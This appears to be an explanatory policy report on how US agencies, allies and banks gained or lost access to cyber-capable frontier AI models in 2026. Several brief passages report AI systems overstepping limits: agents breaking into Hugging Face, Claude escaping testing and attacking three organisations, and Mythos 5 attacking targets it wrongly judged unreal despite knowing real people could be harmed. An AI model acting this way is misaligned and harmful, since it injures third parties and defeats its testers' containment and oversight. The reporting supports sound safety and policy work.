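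Lutnick's final letter attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the controls if the company fails to do so or if circumstances change. Anthropic separately promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

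The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate each technique on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented some of the argument in June, although Commerce would still have had to decide what score justified a ban.

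Foreign defenders waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over access for Glasswing's other members in the United States and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned an open launch, but wrote that at the government's request it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

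TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traces the request to two White House offices, one for cyber-security and one for science and technology. It also cites a report in The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case. Techopedia adds that Lutnick reportedly called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

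CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". The models went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

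### Was it licensing?

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier AI, in which a company may not release a model until an official agrees. The left-leaning think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without a law from Congress. OpenAI may have agreed "voluntarily" to delay GPT-5.6, but it did so just after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

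The administration's main evidence is that the executive order disclaims any mandatory licence, but that disclaimer doesn't cover export controls. There is little left to dispute about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because from 12 June Anthropic needed a licence to serve them to foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it couldn't serve the models to anyone.

It is harder to show that Washington cut off GPT-5.6, because nobody has produced a legal order against it. But OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it could not have launched the model to everyone that morning without consequences.

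Records of what officials told OpenAI about the consequences of refusing would do much to settle the matter. So would the list of preview customers, if it showed that officials had removed names rather than just received them. If a developer released a frontier model over the government's objections without consequences, that would be good evidence for the White House's position.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sought some of the missing facts in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily before ordering it to, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to restore access. The order would look like a targeted response to a threat if Commerce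 had tested the rivals and found Fable distinctly more dangerous, but otherwise it would look much more like permission granted and withdrawn at an official's discretion.

Judging by the public evidence, the critics are right about June, but it is less clear that the arrangement has lasted. Developers have released several stronger models since, and no official has publicly blocked one. But Commerce still claims the power to do so, and the threat of another letter may be enough to make companies ask before they launch.

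### The power since June

No second export order against an AI model had come to light by early December 2026. Commerce returned to the subject of remote access on 15 November, when its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on advanced chips and servers. Data centres that rent out significant computing power to companies based in China now need a licence for the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't cover AI models. Unlike the June letter, it is published and applies to a whole industry, so companies can work out from the text whether they need a licence.

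Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could do something similar for models by publishing the technical thresholds that concern it. One of the bills before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access to controlled items. That would fix one weakness in the June order, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous a model has to be before the government may restrict it.

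The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address that larger problem. The center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to disclose its reasons and be ready to defend them in court.

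## How do US government agencies get and use these models?

While the Commerce Department was deciding in June 2026 who could have Mythos 5, other parts of the US government were already using its predecessor, Mythos Preview, or trying to get it. The NSA and CISA got it outside the usual purchasing route, but most agencies have to wait until a model appears in a government-approved cloud service. Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 sets out what officials should do with such tools but provides no new money for the work.

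### The NSA in April, CISA in June

The NSA was among the first users. Axios reported in April that the agency had Mythos Preview, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*. In early June the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper the model would be useful for breaking into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations or only adapt and set up the model, as Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*.

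If the story, which relies on anonymous sources, is right, the NSA was using Mythos to attack foreign networks as well as to test American ones. These two uses can conflict. An agency that finds a flaw in a foreign ministry's router may want to keep the flaw secret, which leaves every American company with the same router exposed. The US government reviews such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but makes most of the decisions in secret.

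CISA, whose job is defence, waited about two months longer. Other agencies got Mythos first, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). On 11 June Kelley (2026), in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, reported that officials had considered having CISA use the model to scan other agencies' networks. CISA may already have had it by then, because DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported on 17 June that its access had begun about a week earlier. CISA therefore seems to have kept Mythos Preview through the export order of 12 June, which ended everyone's access to Mythos 5.

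CISA and other agencies still had no clear guidance from the White House on using the model. In *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) described agencies clamouring for new AI tools while the White House stayed silent. A department's head of technology would reasonably want to know which networks the model could scan, where its findings would be stored, and whether the president's February order to stop using Anthropic's products still applied.

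CISA now contributes to technical work but has little visible influence on policy. In October, it and the NSA led a group of agencies that published voluntary guidance on stopping models from escaping their test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Earlier that month, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Working with infrastructure operators is one of CISA's main jobs, but Geller found no sign of the agency in the project (2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force a month later. Experts warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As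 the White House touts its AI task force*).

### How the Pentagon shunned Anthropic while the NSA used Mythos

The NSA belongs to the Department of War, which had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March. Under US law, this label is for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* describes the designation as barring federal agencies and defence contractors from using the company's products. The department applied it to Anthropic because of the same quarrel over weapons and surveillance that had led to Trump's February order.

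Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California blocked the designation and the president's wider ban while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully. By 10 June Kelley and DiMolfetta were describing the White House as "slapped down" over its attempted ban.

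CPO Magazine infers that the government must have granted a waiver for at least some intelligence work. Nobody has published one, but a waiver would be a simple explanation. Anthropic had also not refused to allow foreign intelligence work, so it could agree with the NSA on hacking a foreign network while still arguing with the Pentagon about weapons.

The arrangement weakens the security case for the designation, because a department that seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to invite the company's engineers into an agency as secretive as the NSA. Their presence doesn't prove that the fear was insincere, since the NSA could supervise six visitors and isolate the model from its other systems. Still, the designation looks more like pressure in a contract dispute than a finding about the safety of Anthropic's software.

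The NSA's access was not guaranteed either. Defense One reported that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits. Civilian agencies had fewer options, because most could not claim an intelligence need strong enough to justify an exception.

### FedRAMP, the ordinary route

An agency that wants a commercial cloud service normally looks for one authorised under FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for such services. After an assessment, the service gets a level (Low, Moderate or High) that reflects how much harm a breach could do. Other agencies can reuse the assessment, so the supplier doesn't have to repeat it for each customer, but each agency still decides whether to use the service.

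OpenAI obtained Moderate authorisation through FedRAMP 20x, a newer and more automated version of the process, and first offered agencies GPT-5.5 this way. GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, and by 4 August agencies could use it through the approved version of ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). The gap was less than four weeks, probably because OpenAI was adding a model to an already approved service.

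FedRAMP mainly checks the service around a model. It can show that a supplier encrypts an agency's files and controls who can read them, but it doesn't measure whether the model might attack a computer without permission. GPT-5.6 reached agencies only weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models took part in an autonomous cyberattack. FedRAMP approval also doesn't remove a model's cyber safeguards, so an agency that wants fewer refusals needs the developer's approval too.

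The government version also has fewer features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, the web version of ChatGPT supports only chat mode. This is enough for summarising a bug report, but a serious search for vulnerabilities needs a model that can run programs and test its guesses. Agencies with software engineers can build such a system through OpenAI's programming interface, provided they send every request to a separate government address.

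Agencies can use OpenAI's GPT models for more sensitive work through Amazon's government cloud. On 25 June the models received FedRAMP High approval there, along with approval at the Defense Department's impact levels 4 and 5, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified military information. The Pentagon therefore had another American supplier while it was in a dispute with Anthropic.

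Price is becoming less of an obstacle. In September the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, announced a 50% discount on the per-token price agencies pay for ChatGPT models. The deal has no minimum order, according to GSA, and is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal bodies. A city-run water utility might be able to use it, but a private rural hospital or a community bank could not.

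### Binding orders for civilian networks

Section 2 of the executive order gave CISA 30 days to issue "binding operational directives", which civilian agencies must follow. CISA issued one, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, after eight days. It tells agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws quickly and lets them leave less dangerous ones for later (CISA, 2026).

An agency ranks each flaw by whether the affected machine can be reached from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control the attacker would gain. In the most urgent cases the agency has three days to patch, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Sometimes it must also check whether somebody broke in before the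 patch arrived.

This is a sensible way to ration staff time when AI models are producing more bug reports than people can handle. The weak point is the catalogue, because CISA can list a flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack that used it. If a model finds a new flaw and exploits it the same day, the flaw will not be in the catalogue in time to warn the first victim. The other three questions help because an agency can answer them before any attack.

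Agencies had until 7 August to change their policies and until 7 December to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP set the same December date for its cloud suppliers, almost six months earlier than it had planned. Under its new rules, suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the supplier has evidence that they can't. A supplier that needs longer can work under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) says it will then revoke the certification of services that don't comply.

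FedRAMP can therefore take business away from a slow supplier, but CISA has less power over a slow agency. Its earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The new directive doesn't apply directly to federal contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with companies that run systems for them.

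### Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities

Section 2 also directs CISA to "facilitate access" to cyber-security tools for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". This part of the order comes closest to helping defenders who can't afford a security team, but it doesn't entitle them to anything. CISA could comply by giving a hospital a frontier model or by sending it a guide to free scanning software.

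Funding is equally uncertain. The whole order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", so agencies have to pay for the work from budgets that Congress has already approved. The White House budget office must look for existing grants that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". That wording fits a company or university building a tool better than a hospital that needs somebody to install patches. CSIS wants Congress to appropriate money for local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects, which would address the problem more directly.

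In June, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal agencies access to "specific" AI platforms within days, Cybersecurity Dive reported. There is much less public evidence of frontier models reaching hospitals or utilities through CISA. By December, the most concrete offers to small operators came from outside CISA, mainly from OpenAI's $1 billion programme and, for public bodies, the purchasing agency's discount.

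### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The most ambitious part of section 2 is a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI models find. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, with help from the NSA and CISA. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities from across industries.

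Suppose a bank, a software company and a government department each run a frontier model over the same open-source library and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the maintainer gets three long reports and has to work out that they describe one bug. If all three report through Gold Eagle, their reports arrive through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Gold Eagle's software should then check the flaw, merge the reports and judge how urgent the flaw is. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then contact the maintainer and arrange a fix.

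Gold Eagle is also supposed to "deconflict" scanning, so that participants don't all search the same code and neglect the rest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-disclosure firm Luta Security, thinks this will work only for "people inside the tent", because other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like. She told Cybersecurity Dive that coordinating the government's own scans was a more realistic aim (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

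Some duplicate scanning is useful because a second search of the same code may well find something the first one missed, as Anthropic's repeated runs on OpenBSD did. Duplicate reports do more harm because they take up the time of maintainers who are already behind. Merging duplicate reports is therefore probably more useful than preventing duplicate scans.

The clearinghouse can recommend the order in which companies patch flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way of coordinating, with no power to direct companies to fix flaws. The government's intelligence agencies know which flaws foreign hackers are using and which industries they are targeting. The government could pass that information on to developers, and could tell a power company how to protect a controller that has no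 patch.

Luta Security objects that a central body can't set one patching order that suits hospitals, banks and federal agencies, because their priorities differ. That is true, but it is a reason to offer advice instead of a single national list, and Gold Eagle can only advise. A hospital could use the government's warning and still patch its patient-monitoring system before its website.

Delay is a more serious problem. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months for review. In March the security firm Mandiant said patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. At that pace, if attackers found the same flaw while a report waited a month in the queue, the delay would help them more than defenders. Finders can avoid the queue by writing directly to the maintainer, as most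 will probably continue to do.

A database of serious unpatched flaws would also be extremely valuable to a thief, and the Treasury's security doesn't inspire much confidence. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that regulators had to defend their own security practices to a House committee on 1 December after a breach of a Treasury system. The breach may have had nothing to do with Gold Eagle, whose reports go to Carnegie Mellon, but companies deciding whether to share their worst flaws are likely to notice it.

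The Treasury is in charge because it works with banks, and large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive thought this a poor reason, because software maintainers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos argued that the government should restaff CISA and let it do the job Congress gave it. He also thought the private sector was coping well without a new clearinghouse. By August, the Linux Foundation, the security firm Chainguard, and IBM with its subsidiary Red Hat had each launched their own coordination project.

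By early December, Gold Eagle had a way to receive reports and the backing of several agencies, but no public figures had surfaced on how many flaws it had handled or how many patches had followed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out at the launch that nobody had explained how private companies would join or how the information they sent would be protected. In August, Moussouris recommended that officials record a baseline, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

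### Who will do the work?

CISA has a part in three of Section 2's six duties: the directives and access to tools, the clearinghouse, and the search for grants. The agency has lost about a third of its staff, more than a thousand people, since the start of 2025. They include its chief AI officer, whom it had not replaced by May. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says the administration forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials.

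The administration's budget proposal for the next year would cut up to $707 million and as many as 766 full-time posts from CISA, according to Axios. But the agency told employees in the spring that it planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. Even if it hires all 300, they would replace less than a third of those who left, and they would need time to rebuild relationships with utilities and software companies. The executive order widened a government-wide hiring scheme for security specialists, but CISA would have to compete for these recruits with AI companies that pay far more.

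Andersen insisted in June that CISA was ready, and the agency issued its directive well before the deadline, but carrying out a directive takes far more people than writing one. Lisa Perdelwitz, a security adviser at the research firm IANS, worried in *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (IANS, 2026) that the staff losses would leave CISA with programmes that were "administratively complete" but not effective. Some experts also doubt that CISA protected infrastructure effectively even before the cuts, so restoring its old staff numbers might not be enough.

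The other agencies have to do the patching, and many were already missing deadlines before AI models found more flaws for them to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* notes that coordination doesn't supply engineers or time to take systems offline. Old systems make patching harder. One patch from the maintainer of widely used software can serve every agency, but a program that a department commissioned decades ago needs its own patch, and the people who understood the code may have retired.

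AI models could do some of that work, since they can read old code and draft repairs. But an official still has to check that the repairs don't stop benefit payments or lose tax records. If the *Financial Times* is right, even the NSA, which employs some of the government's best hackers, needed half a dozen of Anthropic's engineers to help it use Mythos. A small civilian agency is likely to need more help, but at present it is more likely to get a discount than help from engineers.

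## How do other governments get access?

The leading developers are nearly all American, so other governments have to get the best defensive models from a foreign company, and sometimes have to persuade that company's government as well. They have used four routes. Developers voluntarily supply models to Britain's testing institute, AISI. The British telecoms company BT joined Anthropic's early-access programme. Japan negotiated access for its government and some of its banks. European Union law lets EU officials demand to examine a model. Members of a company programme can use the model to search their own systems for flaws, while testers and regulators mainly learn what the model can do.

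### How Britain's AISI obtains models

AISI depends on developers' goodwill. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that they were working voluntarily with AISI and CAISI to test and strengthen their safeguards (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon). This cooperation can begin well before launch. For example, Anthropic gave AISI early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and the institute tested whether they would sabotage AI safety research.

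The arrangement began to look fragile on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. It did not explain its decision. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a British government spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

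On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The White House wanted American systems to be secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). If the policy covered every new frontier model, US officials must have finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it. The policy could explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this.

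On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, so developers could again give AISI models before release without angering the administration (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Sharing models is still voluntary, and Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued in September that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts somewhat against his forecast, but the administration changed its mind within three weeks and could do so again.

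AISI's tests don't fix vulnerabilities in anyone's systems, even when it gets a model early. British operators that want to search their own systems for vulnerabilities have to get a model some other way.

### BT in Project Glasswing

On 9 June 2026 BT became the first British company to confirm that it had joined Project Glasswing, according to Computer Weekly's *BT looks to strengthen network defences with Project Glasswing* (2026). BT runs much of the country's telephone and broadband network, so its security fixes can protect millions of customers.

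Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5. Access was partly restored on 26 June, but this did not help BT because it was for American organisations, according to the headline of The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). BT may have kept the older Mythos Preview, as some members did, but Anthropic has not published a list of those members.

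The US government may also have gained a say in who joins. In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need explicit government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The official's reply didn't address partner lists specifically, so it remains unclear whether they need approval. Since October, Glasswing's former members, including BT, have been in the tier that Anthropic vets jointly with the US government, so BT may need the government's agreement to access future models.

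### Negotiated access: Japan and the EU's cyber agency

Japan asked the US government as well as Anthropic for access to Mythos. On 12 May 2026 executives from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan. The American side said it would look favourably on giving them the model, according to Jiji Press (*Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Jiji also reported that Bessent told Japan's finance minister the same day that the government and Japanese companies would get access within two weeks (*Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*). The organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing three weeks later, on 2 June, included the Japanese government and several financial institutions (*Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*).

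Neither side published separate terms for Japan, so Glasswing's ordinary terms presumably applied. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office planned to work with companies and IT firms to fix programs. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, including electricity and water, but the government would not disclose whether any company outside finance had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister, urged officials to consider how to extend access to the other industries. The government also wanted models from several developers, and OpenAI had already indicated it would supply one.

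Washington was reportedly suspicious of a South Korean telecoms company in June, which suggests that being in an allied country does not guarantee access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards such models. A government needs no permission to keep using an open-weight model it has downloaded, though the model may be weaker than the restricted American ones.

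The EU's ENISA waited longer than Japan. The Next Web reported that it began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1. This is more consistent with the June reports that ENISA had never had access than with those that it had lost it. The delay left ENISA with a head start of only about two months before Moonshot published a comparable open-weight model in November.

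### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a stronger legal position than ENISA. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information and documents from a developer, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, and The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American executive order and its classified threshold.

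The first test of the powers concerns two similar incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 14 October 2026).

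On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission may not win. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers these incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside the laboratory but is harder to defend for one that breaks into other companies. Even so, the Commission would have to show that the law as written already covers such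 a case.

### Does inspecting a model help a defender?

An inspector may learn a great deal about a model without being able to use it to defend anything. If the AI Office evaluated Mythos 5.2 under Article 92 and found that it could break into hospital networks, the Office could question Anthropic about its safeguards and perhaps fine the company. But a hospital in Lyon would still need access to the model, or a security company that had access, to find the weaknesses in its own network. ENISA's experience suggests that these powers do little to help defenders get access. The EU already had them in September, when ENISA, its cyber agency, was getting an older model by negotiation.

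Inspection can still help defenders indirectly. They can use test results to learn which attacks to prepare for, and the threat of a fine may make developers more careful with dangerous models. But the same threat can discourage developers from cooperating voluntarily. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

Germany faces this problem as it builds its own testing institute. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a German AI Security Institute, inspired by Britain's. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research group, the institute will start as a "virtual" body that draws on two existing agencies, the Federal Network Agency and the BSI, which handles information security. A government spokesperson said in early August that this core was already operating and exchanging technical knowledge with partners in France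 and Britain.

Both agencies have enforcement powers, and the Federal Network Agency also has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany. A developer that showed the institute an unreleased model might therefore fear that the agency would use what it learned to ask the Commission to take action. LawAI suggests that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing that identifies a developer. That limit seems reasonable in exchange for earlier access, provided the institute can still warn somebody quickly about an urgent danger.

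The institute will also need people who can run the tests. British AISI has £66 million a year and pays more than the rest of the civil service, while ordinary German public-sector pay is far below what AI companies offer. LawAI proposes a state-owned company, which could get exemptions from the usual pay rules. Until Germany has its own testers and models to test, it will depend on what foreign institutes choose to share. Thurnherr (2025) argued that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with partners, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case according to domestic priorities. Germany could learn a lot from this arrangement but would have little say over what it received.

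### How allies reacted to the June cutoff

The cutoff for foreign governments came soon after access had widened. On 3 June Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, welcomed the opening to "like-minded nations" as a major step forward, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived nine days later.

European leaders met President Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian that month. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting. In its view, the episode showed that the US government could cut off allies' access to a frontier model overnight, and it strengthened calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control.

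Japan's plan to use several developers protects it only partly, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to the US government. When OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview at that government's request, it named "global partners" among those who would lose out, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

### May American companies share models with allies before release?

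Nobody outside the companies and the US government can be sure how other governments get access. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify whether a foreign institute can be a trusted partner. If AISI can be one, it might have to wait a month while the US government goes first, but it could still test the model before the public release. In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Telegraph's report suggests that the administration now allows this for Britain, but Germany and Japan can't tell whether the same applies to them. The Center for American Progress complains that a secret framework doesn't reassure allies.

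American officials have a reasonable argument for getting access before other governments. A spy or thief could steal a model that finds flaws in American government systems and use it against them, and each new recipient adds staff who could leak it and accounts that an attacker could steal. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists theft, tampering and weaponisation by adversaries among the risks of giving outsiders access. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the model's parameters on their own servers and letting partners use it remotely.

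Keeping the parameters safe doesn't stop a model from misbehaving while a partner tests it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Every new testing site therefore needs strong containment. But OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the risk of such incidents is a weak reason to exclude the British in particular.

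The case for sharing is that allies run much of the same software. If a Japanese bank finds and reports a flaw in a widely used library, every American bank that installs the patch benefits. Foreign testers can also catch mistakes that American ones miss. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. He called the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

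These benefits depend on what allies do with the flaws they find. A foreign intelligence service might keep a flaw secret for its own spying, as the NSA might, and then Americans would gain nothing from its access. In return for early access, the US government could ask partner governments to report serious flaws to the software's maintainers. On that condition, sharing models with close allies before release would probably protect Americans more than it endangered them, at least where the partner can contain the model safely. A short American review before sharing would do little harm, but a month-long one would shorten allied defenders' head start by as large a share as it shortens American defenders'.

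## What have banks and their supervisors done?

Banks were among the first companies outside the technology industry to use Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Project Glasswing's launch partners. Financial supervisors reacted just as quickly and have since pressed banks to patch faster and prepare for worse attacks, but they have much less power over the companies that supply the models.

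### Why finance was early

Large banks can afford frontier models and employ security teams who can check what the models find. They also write much of their own software, so they can repair many flaws without waiting for a supplier. Criminals have always had a financial reason to attack banks.

Banks also run much of the same software. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that one flaw in a widely used product could let attackers into many institutions at once. In May, Anthropic gave the example of a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. The model built an exploit for forging the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which a criminal could have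 used to run a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have since patched the flaw, and the update protects every bank whose customers install it.

Banks also have supervisors who can question them and set deadlines. American regulators already make banks hold some capital against operational risks, including cyberattacks (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, 2026).

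### Which banks have the models?

The full list of banks with early access isn't public. Besides JPMorganChase, several Japanese financial institutions joined Glasswing in June. The ESRB says access went mainly to American institutions at first and later, before the June cutoff, to some in the EU, though not in every member country. It also lists financial institutions among the users of OpenAI's Daybreak but doesn't name any.

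Banks have published very little about their results, and the best-known success was reported by the supplier, Anthropic. It said in May that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer, after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Anthropic didn't name the bank or explain what the model had detected, so outsiders can't tell whether the bank's ordinary fraud checks would have caught the transfer anyway. The case suggests that banks may use these models for more than searching code.

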